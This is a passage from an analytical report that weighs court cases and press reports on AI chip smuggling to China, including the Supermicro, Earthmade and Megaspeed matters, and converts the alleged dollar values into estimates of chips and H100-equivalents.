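The number of chips seized is also uncertain. The Justice Department valued the seizures at over $50 million, but described them as GPUs in the headline of its announcement and as Nvidia technology and cash in the text. At the same price, the seized chips numbered at most about 1,400, and fewer if the total included cash.

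Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing hearing scheduled for 18 February 2026. Ganjei called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case. Hsu's admission remains the largest by a defendant outside the Supermicro case.

### The orders that fell through

Besides the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors brought one other case in the spring of 2026, against Zheng, Kelly and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta. It began with a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership", which Kelly set up in May 2023. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, the men wanted to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand.

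Gerut reports that in October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. The group had invented Thai customers and faked the certificates saying who would use the machines. One company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second order, for 500 servers with a controlled chip, also failed. Nvidia told CRN, a trade publication, that the men "did not receive GPUs from us".

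Six hundred servers with eight GPUs each would have held 4,800 chips, slightly more than Hsu's $160 million would buy at $35,000 each. No chips from these orders reached China. Prosecutors describe no deals that Kelly completed. He wrote in his 2024 pitch that there were millions in profit on each order, which might suggest that he had completed some, but he was looking for partners and had reason to exaggerate.

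In mid-May, Gerut wrote that the government still had until June to decide on formal charges, so the case was then at the complaint stage, although CRN called the charges an indictment. Zheng was in custody without bail, and the other two had surrendered.

### Earthmade Computer

In the largest and newest of the smaller cases, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in the City of Industry, near Los Angeles, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors had charged him with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The three counts are conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors say Lui and his partners shipped the servers in 2023 and 2024, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit. Any estimate compiled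 from public cases before October 2026 therefore leaves out these servers.

Lui allegedly told the manufacturers that the customers were in Malaysia or Singapore, where American companies could send such servers without a licence at the time. One order was for 27 servers with H100s, at about $7.6 million. They went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, according to Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged partners emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone on to China. The email is better evidence than a seller's boast to a reporter, because its author had no obvious reason to falsely confess to a government official.

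The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reports in *Mỹ bắt nghi phạm tuồn máy chủ AI* (2026) that the 27 servers were part of an order for 70. Another 92 servers allegedly went through Singapore and Malaysia to Hong Kong and then to a company in Hangzhou. Prosecutors also say Lui used a false identity to create records for a Malaysian customer that did no real business. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies.

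An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold technology worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Chinese government. The only recipient the newspaper describes is a company, though it could have been buying for the state.

Prosecutors asked the court to hold Lui without bail. All of the figures in his case are allegations that no court has tested.

### From $300 million to a number of chips

Prosecutors usually give a value in dollars, while the national estimates are in chips. Lui's order can be used to convert between the two. Its 27 servers, with eight GPUs each, hold 216 GPUs, so the $7.6 million price works out to about $35,000 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the server cost. At that price, $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 GPUs in about 1,070 servers. If they were all H100s, that would be 8,500 H100e.

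The assumption of eight GPUs per server is fairly safe. Each of the 27 servers cost about $281,000, slightly less than the lowest price the Wall Street Journal found in China for an eight-GPU H100 server in 2024. If each had held four GPUs, Lui would have paid about $70,000 per H100, far more than the going rate.

A bigger problem is that the $300 million may be what Earthmade's customers paid rather than what Earthmade paid, in which case the price per server was probably higher. At the $400,000 per server the Malaysian broker William charged, $300 million would buy 750 servers, or 6,000 GPUs. At the average of about $227,000 per server in English's failed order, it would buy about 10,600 GPUs, although 150 of the 750 servers he ordered had no controlled chips and may have been cheaper.

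Lui is also accused of exporting A100s, which are cheaper and less powerful than H100s. An A100 cost about 40% as much as an H100 in 2024, or about $14,000 with a proportionate share of the server. If the $300 million was split evenly between the two, it would have bought about 10,700 A100s and 4,300 H100s. That makes 15,000 chips, nearly double the first estimate, but only about 7,700 H100e. The mix therefore affects the chip count much more than the total computing power.

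Prosecutors may also have trouble proving the full amount. The press accounts describe shipments of 27 and 92 servers, about a ninth of the 1,070 that the total implies. The $176 million in payments would cover about 5,000 GPUs at $35,000 each. The rest may be in the indictment or in evidence that prosecutors have not yet released.

The table puts the five cases side by side. The GPU counts for Hao Global and Earthmade use the $35,000 price.

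| Case and date made public | Chips and value | Route | Reached China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | over 200 H100s; "tens of millions of dollars" in all | from California, with customers declared in Singapore and Japan | alleged: 200 H100s, perhaps 800 | apparently one guilty plea, with a sentence of a year and a day |
| Janford Realtor, November 2025 | 400 A100s, ten H100 machines, 50 H200s; $3.89 million in payments | Malaysia and Thailand | alleged: the 400 A100s, about 130 H100e | four people charged |
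| Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper), December 2025 | H100s and H200s; at least $160 million, including attempts | from the US under false descriptions to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | partly admitted: about 1,700 to 4,500 GPUs | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; Yuan and Gong charged |
| Zheng, Kelly and English, March 2026 | A100s, H100s and A800s; one order of $170 million | Thailand, as planned | none from the two known orders | three people charged |
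| Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | A100s and H100s; over $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore, partly through Hong Kong | alleged: about 8,500 GPUs | Lui charged |

Together the five cases come to between 8,000 and 16,000 H100e, if Earthmade shipped between 6,000 and 10,600. That is 1% to 2.5% of Epoch AI's central estimate for China. More than half of the five-case total depends on the Earthmade indictment. Defendants have admitted to a few thousand chips, in Houston and apparently in Los Angeles.

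### Why the published totals differ

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) put the total at roughly $974 million in late November 2026, and *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) repeated the figure a day later. That total covers the Supermicro, Earthmade, Hao Global and Janford cases but not ALX or Zheng. Counting all six cases and using a much larger figure for Supermicro gives about $3 billion.

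| Case | In the $974 million total | In a six-case total of about $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $510 million | $2.5 billion |
| Earthmade | $300 million | $300 million |
| Hao Global | $160 million | $160 million |
| Janford | $3.89 million | $3.89 million |
| ALX | left out | tens of millions |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | left out | up to $170 million, for an order that failed |

The six cases are almost certainly the ones behind the government's joint statement, which gave the value only as "billions of dollars". The number of defendants supports this. Prosecutors charged two people in the ALX case, four over Janford, three in Operation Gatekeeper, three in the Zheng case (Zheng, Kelly and English), three over Supermicro, and Lui. That makes sixteen, and Hao Global itself is the seventeenth.

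Nearly all of the gap between the totals comes from the Supermicro case. The $2.5 billion is what one company in Southeast Asia spent on servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of those servers reached China, a figure that covers only late April to mid-May 2025.

$974 million is the more useful total for chips that allegedly reached China, partly by luck. The Hao Global figure includes chips that never left the United States, which Faisal's headline does not make clear, and Dennis notes that the Janford figure measures payments received. Subtracting the $100 million that Ganjei said investigators had stopped and adding the $28.5 million ALX invoice gives about $900 million. Without the subtraction, the total is about $1 billion. In both cases, the Supermicro servers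 from those few weeks in 2025 account for more than half.

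## What does the Supermicro case show?

One indictment accounts for about half of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known smuggling cases. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed it on 19 March 2026, accusing three people of diverting servers made by the Californian company Supermicro.

The most senior defendant is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro in 1993 and sat on its board when agents arrested him. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Prosecutors charged all three with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The export-control charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Supermicro itself is not a defendant.

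### How the servers allegedly travelled

Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. They allegedly told executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call only "Company-1", to order Supermicro servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the machines in the United States and sent them to its Taiwan facilities, then on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China.

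Prosecutors say two Supermicro managers, Liaw and Chang, helped the buyer, Company-1, deceive Supermicro. As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment.

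The evidence includes text messages between Liaw and a Company-1 executive, according to *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). In January 2025, after Washington had announced new export restrictions for that spring, Liaw wrote, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he promised to ship "all your 512 x B200" by February. In March the executive sent him a news article about people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips and said he was very concerned. Liaw allegedly reassured him and kept asking about orders. Prosecutors will presumably use that exchange to argue that Liaw knew the sales were unlawful.

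### The dummy servers

Supermicro audited Company-1 at least twice. For the first audit, in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Supermicro's own staff. The second, in August 2025, was supposed to be stricter. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers had gone to China, so Sun and Chang filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas in Supermicro boxes.

Sun said the job would take about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. On the day of the audit, Supermicro's compliance employee was allegedly off site, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun texted Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw allegedly replied, "That's spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

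In December 2025, BIS sent its own officer to inspect the servers. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing some of the same replicas by peeling off labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them elsewhere. Sun allegedly told the officer that his name was Michael and that he worked for Company-1's law firm.

If the account is right, it casts more doubt on end-use checks than the earlier reports of copied serial numbers, in which smugglers had to fool an outside inspector. In August 2025 the manufacturer, which knows best what its servers look like, apparently accepted a warehouse full of fakes because the people running the check were part of the scheme or had been lured away.

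### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The $2.5 billion is Supermicro's total server sales to Company-1 in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not allege that all of those servers went to China, although news reports often put it that way. For example, AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* says prosecutors allege that at least $2.5 billion in technology "was moved".

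The indictment says that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China, in a passage that Epoch AI quotes. Because "most" could mean anything above half, Epoch AI treats the diverted amount as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

The $510 million in servers allegedly diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 is a minimum. Prosecutors give the figure as "at least approximately" $510 million, and it covers only machines assembled in the United States and only about three weeks of a scheme that ran for roughly two years. It can't be scaled up by time, because at that pace Company-1 would have reached the whole $2.5 billion in about 15 weeks. The diversions came just before the 13 May deadline in Liaw's texts, which the defendants were probably rushing to beat.

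Officials have also described the scale loosely. In the Justice Department's release, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers". That can't be right if the $510 million figure is correct, because fewer than 1,000 servers would have cost over $510,000 each, more than the Financial Times found Chinese buyers paying for B200 machines that summer. The same official's statement has "significant quantities" instead in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York.

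### From dollars to chips

Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The chip count works out to $31,250 per chip, or about 10,000 eight-GPU servers at $250,000 each. The H100e figure assumes that half the chips were B200s and half were H100s or H200s, an average of about 1.76 H100e per chip.

Epoch AI's price looks a little low. Greg Lui allegedly paid about $281,000 per H100 server in the Earthmade case. For B200s, PC Gamer cites a Financial Times figure of about $489,000 per rack in China, roughly 50% above the American price. That puts the American price near $326,000, or about $41,000 per chip if each rack held eight. Epoch AI's figure is not unreasonable, because a customer spending billions may have got a discount. The last column of the table assumes no discount and uses the midpoint of the two American prices, about $304,000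 per server.

| Alleged quantity | Value | Servers | Chips | H100e at Epoch AI's price | H100e at the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold to Company-1 | $2.5 billion | 10,000 | 80,000 | 141,000 | about 116,000 |
| Diverted to China, lowest reading of "most" | $1.25 billion | 5,000 | 40,000 | about 71,000 | about 58,000 |
| Diverted in about three weeks of spring 2025 | $510 million | about 2,000 | about 16,000 | about 29,000 | about 24,000 |

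The estimate of computing power depends less on the assumed price than on which purchases are counted. Using the higher price instead of Epoch AI's reduces the estimate by about a sixth, while counting only what the specific allegation covers, instead of everything Company-1 bought, reduces it by four fifths.

The mix of chips also matters, more than it did for Earthmade, because B200s at these prices provide about twice as many H100e per dollar as H100s. If the $510 million went entirely on B200s at $326,000 per server, it bought about 12,500 chips, or 31,000 H100e. If it went entirely on H100s and H200s at $281,000 per server, it bought about 14,500 chips, or 14,500 H100e.

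Prosecutors name the B200, H100 and H200 but have not given a breakdown. Epoch AI's guess that the B200 made up half may be too low. Company-1 brought Supermicro $99.7 million in fiscal 2024, which ended that June, and ranked 11th among its customers. (ServerNews, a Russian technology site, gives the $99.7 million as revenue for the fourth quarter alone.) Either way, most of the $2.5 billion came later, and the B200 was on sale for much of that time.

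The August 2025 audit allows a check that doesn't depend on price. If the 2,107 units that Sun reported stood in for real eight-GPU servers, the missing machines held about 16,900 chips. That is close to the table's figure for spring 2025, although nobody has shown that they were the same machines, and only about a fifth of the chips Epoch AI attributes to Company-1. The audit may have covered only some of the purchases, or a large share of the $2.5 billion may have come after August. Sun's number comes from a text to a partner that prosecutors quoted, not from an inventory.

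Some of these servers may be among those the Financial Times found on sale in China in mid-2025, so adding the two amounts could count them twice.

### OBON and the missing data centres

In May 2026 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, identified Company-1 as OBON Corp, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative. Its sources also said that some of the servers went to Alibaba. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business ties with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and that its data centres had never used banned Nvidia chips. Both names come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, though later articles sometimes present them as established. The identification of OBON is better supported, since investigators must know which company bought the servers but would have to follow the brokers inside China to trace the end customers.

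US officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed the smuggling. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, OBON would have needed about 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity for its servers and did not have it. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres running, so a site of that size would have been well known.

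The 100 megawatts fits the chip count, since it comes to 10 kilowatts for each of 10,000 servers, about what an eight-GPU H100 server draws at full load. But the officials may well have started from the same $2.5 billion, so the match doesn't independently confirm the count.

Nvidia rejected the criticism. "A startup's growth plan in a friendly nation is an opportunity for America," a spokesperson said, "not a 'red flag' to be feared." Nvidia argued that a young company can borrow against its servers, which helps it secure the data-centre space it lacks.

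Some cloud companies do grow that way, and a start-up that orders a few hundred servers before its building is ready is not suspicious. That explanation is less convincing for $2.5 billion of hardware, which loses value every month it sits in a warehouse. The allegation about false leases also suggests that Supermicro's compliance staff treated the missing space as a warning sign, since there would be little reason to fake a lease if nobody was asking. The same allegation weakens the case against Nvidia somewhat, because Nvidia might have received convincing paperwork if it had asked OBON for proof of space. But it could have compared the orders with Thailand's total capacity without needing anything from the buyer.

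Supermicro was better placed than Nvidia to make that comparison, because it had the orders, the leases and the right to audit.

### What has happened to the defendants

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Three match the original charges and the fourth is conspiring to obstruct justice. The evidence now includes a participant's admission that there was a conspiracy to get these servers to China. Press accounts of the plea don't include the number of servers he admitted to diverting, so the plea does little to narrow the range between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

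Sun pleaded guilty under a plea agreement whose terms are not public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027. Courts often wait to sentence cooperating witnesses until they have testified, so the late date may mean he will testify against Liaw.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. In June the court moved his trial to March 2027, though some reports still give the date as 2 November 2026. His lawyer had disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena and had argued that the company's response could produce documents useful to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang has not appeared in the case, and US authorities consider him a fugitive.

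The trial could settle some questions about quantity, because prosecutors will want to show the jury shipping records and messages about delivery addresses in China. If Liaw pleads guilty first, most of that material may never become public.

### Supermicro's own review

Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders in March that the company appeared to have been a victim of the scheme. In August its independent directors finished reviewing the transactions in the indictment and "a selection of other customers who bought restricted products". *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that they found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the scheme. Supermicro dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules.

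The review reveals little about where the chips went. The company published few details, and the word "current" leaves out Liaw, who had already resigned. The directors also found no evidence that Supermicro had sold controlled products to banned companies or individuals. That could be true even if every allegation in the indictment is too, because Company-1 was allowed to buy the servers and the alleged offence was sending them on to China.

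In 2024, after Supermicro's auditor resigned, a board member examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had evaded export controls or known of diversion. Prosecutors say the scheme was under way at the time. Supermicro's export-control programme dates from a case in the 2000s, when the company pleaded guilty to illegally exporting computer equipment that had reached Iran through a distributor in Dubai.

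Two outside inquiries continue. The prosecutors who charged Liaw issued the grand jury subpoena, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has asked for documents about customers including Company-1.

### Taiwan's investigation

Taiwanese prosecutors have their own case over Supermicro servers. On 20 May 2026, investigators working for prosecutors in the northern port city of Keelung searched 12 locations and seized 50 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. A court then ordered three men detained. According to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*, the men bought servers in Taiwan and shipped them by sea under papers that gave a false product name and a destination in Northeast Asia. More than ten servers had already reached Hong Kong, and prosecutors did not yet know whether these had gone on to the mainland.

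The charges are for forged documents because the export controls the men allegedly evaded are American. A spokesperson for the prosecutors said the case began independently and had no direct link to the US indictment, though further investigation might find one, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan seeks to detain three in Nvidia chip smuggling crackdown*. Supermicro says that its cooperation led to the seizure and that the buyers obtained the 50 servers by deception from an authorised reseller.

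Around the end of June, prosecutors detained two Supermicro employees in Taiwan, and two more were released on bail, according to *Taiwan detains super micro workers in China smuggling probe* (2026). Prosecutors also detained a manager at Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor. Supermicro said that it was not a target of the investigation and had been helping the authorities for months.

On 24 August, Keelung prosecutors indicted eight people, including senior managers at Taiwanese firms and at the Taiwan branches of international companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reports nine indictments and identifies the chips as B300s.

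The quantities are small compared with Company-1's. At eight GPUs each, the 50 seized servers held 400 chips, or about 1,000 H100e if they were Blackwells of roughly B200 speed. None of those servers reached China. The ten or more servers that reached Hong Kong held at least 80 chips, or about 200 H100e on the same assumption.

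## What have investigations in Singapore and Malaysia found?

The export controls that smugglers evade are American. Like the prosecutors in Keelung, investigators in Singapore and Malaysia can pursue only what their own countries' laws forbid, so even a conviction may not show where the chips ended up.

### What each country can prosecute

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, a position its Ministry of Home Affairs repeated in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. It does prosecute people who lie to get the goods. Section 424B of its Penal Code punishes fraud by false representation with up to 20 years in prison. In the ministry's *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the home affairs minister describes the offence as making false statements to induce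 someone to do what they otherwise would not have done.

If a Singapore company tells Dell that it will use a batch of servers itself and then sells them to someone else, prosecutors have to prove that the company lied to Dell, but not that the servers held restricted chips or went to China. Anyone who handles the benefits of the fraud, which can include the servers themselves, can also face money-laundering charges.

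Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips. Since July 2025, however, anyone who exports, re-exports or tranships high-performance US AI chips from or through the country has needed a permit from its trade ministry, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. Giving customs false information about such goods is a separate offence. Chips that left Malaysia for China in early 2025 needed no such permit, so even if Malaysian investigators proved that the chips had left, they could prosecute only a false customs declaration, if there was one.

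### Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life

After an anonymous tip-off, Singapore's police and customs officers carried out raids in February 2025 and arrested nine people. On 27 February, prosecutors charged three of them: Alan Wei, chief executive of the technology company Aperia International; Aaron Woon, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who allegedly controlled a separate firm, Luxuriate Your Life.

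Shanmugam told reporters a few days later that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them on to Malaysia. He did not know whether the servers had stayed there. He said the government had "assessed" that the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but that he could not say so with more certainty. Singapore had asked the United States and Malaysia for information because it could not see what happened outside its borders.

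In June 2025, prosecutors in court valued the purchases at about US$390 million. CNA's *More investigations needed for 3 men accused of fraud* gives the split as about $250 million for Wei and Woon and $140 million for Li. At that time, police had examined 35 of the 53 electronic devices in the case and were still waiting for foreign agencies to reply. Prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia International's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, in April 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). By then the police had looked into 22 people and companies.

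Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), published in July, gives the fullest account of the allegations. Police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 Wei, Woon and Lim told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of three Aperia companies would be the end-user of the servers. Each of the three faces eight fraud charges over those statements, as do the Aperia companies. Li allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out, and that he was only an employee. The suppliers are the alleged victims, and The Edge Singapore notes that prosecutors have not accused them or Nvidia of wrongdoing.

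Wei also faces money-laundering charges over a house worth S$55 million. He allegedly put more than S$38 million of criminal gains into it between July and October 2024 (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). That is about US$29 million, or more than a tenth of the value of the $250 million in servers. If the money was profit on resale, Aperia's customers paid a clear premium, as would be expected if they could not buy directly from Dell.

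Details of those customers emerged on 13 November 2026, when prosecutors charged a fifth person. Shi Bingzhe, 34, was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. According to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*, the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the benefits of fraud. Shi faces 41 charges of consenting to the purchases, one for each transaction, and his case returns to court on 4 January 2027.

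These charges support the claim that Aperia was not the real end-user, since it allegedly resold the servers within Singapore. They don't show who received the servers after Superphi and NJ Global. In Li's case, prosecutors allege that his servers went to Malaysia and then to a third destination, which they have not identified, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026).

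### How many chips the Singapore charges cover

At eight GPUs each, 917 servers would hold 7,336 chips. Epoch AI's list of known cases, which predates the charges against Shi, attributes about 10,000 chips to Aperia and 5,600 to Li Ming. Epoch calculated both numbers by dividing the dollar value of each case by $25,000, the usual American price of a single H100 in 2024. But the charges concern complete servers, which cost more per GPU. Greg Lui allegedly paid about $35,000 per H100 in California, including the rest of the server. At that price, both estimates would be more than a quarter lower.

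| Purchases | Value | Epoch AI's count | Count at $35,000 per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aperia, from its suppliers | $250 million | 10,000 | 7,100 |
| Li Ming, from Supermicro | $140 million | 5,600 | 4,000 |
| Superphi and NJ Global, from Aperia | over $100 million | not listed | at least 2,900 |

The 917 servers should not be added to Aperia's total, because Aperia had to buy them before it could sell them. They contain 7,336 chips, fewer than Epoch AI's figure of 10,000. At the higher price, they would have cost Aperia slightly more than the $250 million. That is possible, because the $250 million comes from the first charges, which concerned only Dell and Supermicro. Police later added Asus and a longer period without giving a new total.

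Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, a Bulgarian report that draws on Singaporean media, values the servers at more than US$100 million, or about $109,000 each. That is less than half the price of an eight-GPU H100 server. It does match the price of an eight-GPU A100 server, at about $14,000 per chip. If all 917 were A100 machines, they would amount to only about 2,300 H100e. Many of the servers may instead have held no GPUs. Fakti reports that the Singaporean authorities don't claim every server had Nvidia chips, although Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes all of them as containing restricted hardware. It is also possible that "more than $100 million" loosely describes a much larger sum. Until the trial settles this, 7,336 is best read as an upper limit for these transactions.

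Epoch AI's separate entries for Aperia and Li Ming do not appear to overlap. Prosecutors gave the court two amounts, totaling $390 million, for different buyers who made different statements to their suppliers. Press reports often combine the two cases because police announced the arrests together.

Li Ming's case more plausibly overlaps with that of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company that is the second-largest entry on Epoch AI's list. According to ETV Bharat, the Wall Street Journal reported that Li was deeply involved in Megaspeed's business and had worked for years with Alice Huang, its former chief executive. If some of his servers went to Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres, Epoch AI could have counted them twice, once under his name and again among Megaspeed's missing chips.

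However, Li and Megaspeed seem to have used different suppliers, which suggests that they didn't handle the same chips. Li bought from Supermicro, which says that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to Soha's *Megaspeed, Singapore nói rõ về các vụ việc liên quan Alice Huang*, a Vietnamese article that cites Reuters. Epoch AI understands that Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia and from Aivres, an American server maker. Megaspeed could still have received chips from Li's company, but even a complete overlap would reduce the total by at most 5,600 chips.

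### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, part of a Chinese video-game business, and took its present name in March 2023. It joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme that November after telling Nvidia that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was an anchor customer, according to the Journal. It rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, mainly to Chinese clients. American rules generally allowed this at the time, and the smuggling totals exclude chips used this way.

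Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters profile, Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to estimate that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. Thairath reports that more than half were Blackwells. The New York Times gives a similar figure of $4.8 billion between June 2024 and February 2026, which The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026) repeats. The two totals may rest on similar data, because the New York Times had earlier used trade records to count shipments to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. The company's own accounts are a better check, and its $3 billion of assets at the end of 2024 is at least the same order of magnitude as these totals.

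In those accounts, Megaspeed reported investing only $844,555 in 2024, which is odd because a cloud company normally records cash spent on servers as investment. It could have bought the servers on credit or leased them, and neither would necessarily appear as investment. Companies that hold goods for resale also record the cost elsewhere.

Megaspeed had a real customer for computing outside China. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*, which summarises a Reuters investigation, describes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, both from Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Each works out to about $3.45 million per system, so these are probably complete 72-GPU racks. Together the 1,055 racks would hold about 76,000 GPUs. It is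 unclear how many Megaspeed delivered, and the $13.3 billion in deals is nearly three times the value of its recorded imports. The documents don't show any hardware going to China.

### How the gap of 50,000 arises

Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres and, according to the Bloomberg passage that Epoch AI quotes, "cataloged Megaspeed-owned servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". That is 50,000 fewer than the 136,000 Megaspeed imported. Epoch AI values the difference at about $1.7 billion, which matches Megaspeed's average import price of roughly $34,000 per chip.

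Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the missing chips are B200s, which gives about 111,000 H100e. If only half were B200s, the estimate would fall to about 87,500 H100e. Nobody has published a list of the missing machines.

Different people made these two counts for different purposes, and the difference between them could have several innocent causes. The simplest is that the chips were still in their boxes. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that data centres often keep servers boxed for weeks or months before setting them up, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. Megaspeed may also have been waiting for space. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* reports that Bridge Data Centres had earmarked 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site for Megaspeed but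 had reassigned it to another cloud provider by February 2026. At 10 kilowatts per eight-GPU server, that is enough power for about 55,000 Hopper GPUs, although fewer Blackwells, so Megaspeed could have planned to install about as many GPUs there as are missing.

Timing could explain another part of the gap. The customs total runs to November 2025, and Nvidia's list would omit any servers that arrived after its last visit. This part is probably modest, because Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 and later arrivals would have had to come from earlier orders or other suppliers.

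The customs figure could also be too high. It combines the records of two countries, so a server that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia might appear twice. It also depends on converting entries for servers and racks into numbers of GPUs, and mistaking an eight-GPU server for a 72-GPU rack would overstate the total by 64. Megaspeed might also have sold some machines to another operator in the region. Those machines would not be on Nvidia's list, which covered only servers that Megaspeed owned. A sale to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent would generally have been lawful.

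The suspicious explanation is that Megaspeed or someone close to it sent the chips to China. Apart from the gap itself, the main evidence for this is that Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to investigate the shipments it received. Huang testified that Nvidia eventually came to think Megaspeed did not want every box inspected. If the missing chips were in the boxes, opening them would have cleared Megaspeed at once. A cloud provider might have other reasons to refuse, such as its customers' confidentiality, but 50,000 chips is a lot to leave unexplained for that reason.

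Epoch AI therefore allows for anywhere between zero and 50,000 having been diverted to China. The true number could be higher, because Bloomberg gives its import figure as a minimum and the Supermicro case suggests that an inspector can count fake servers as real.

### Chips in Shanghai

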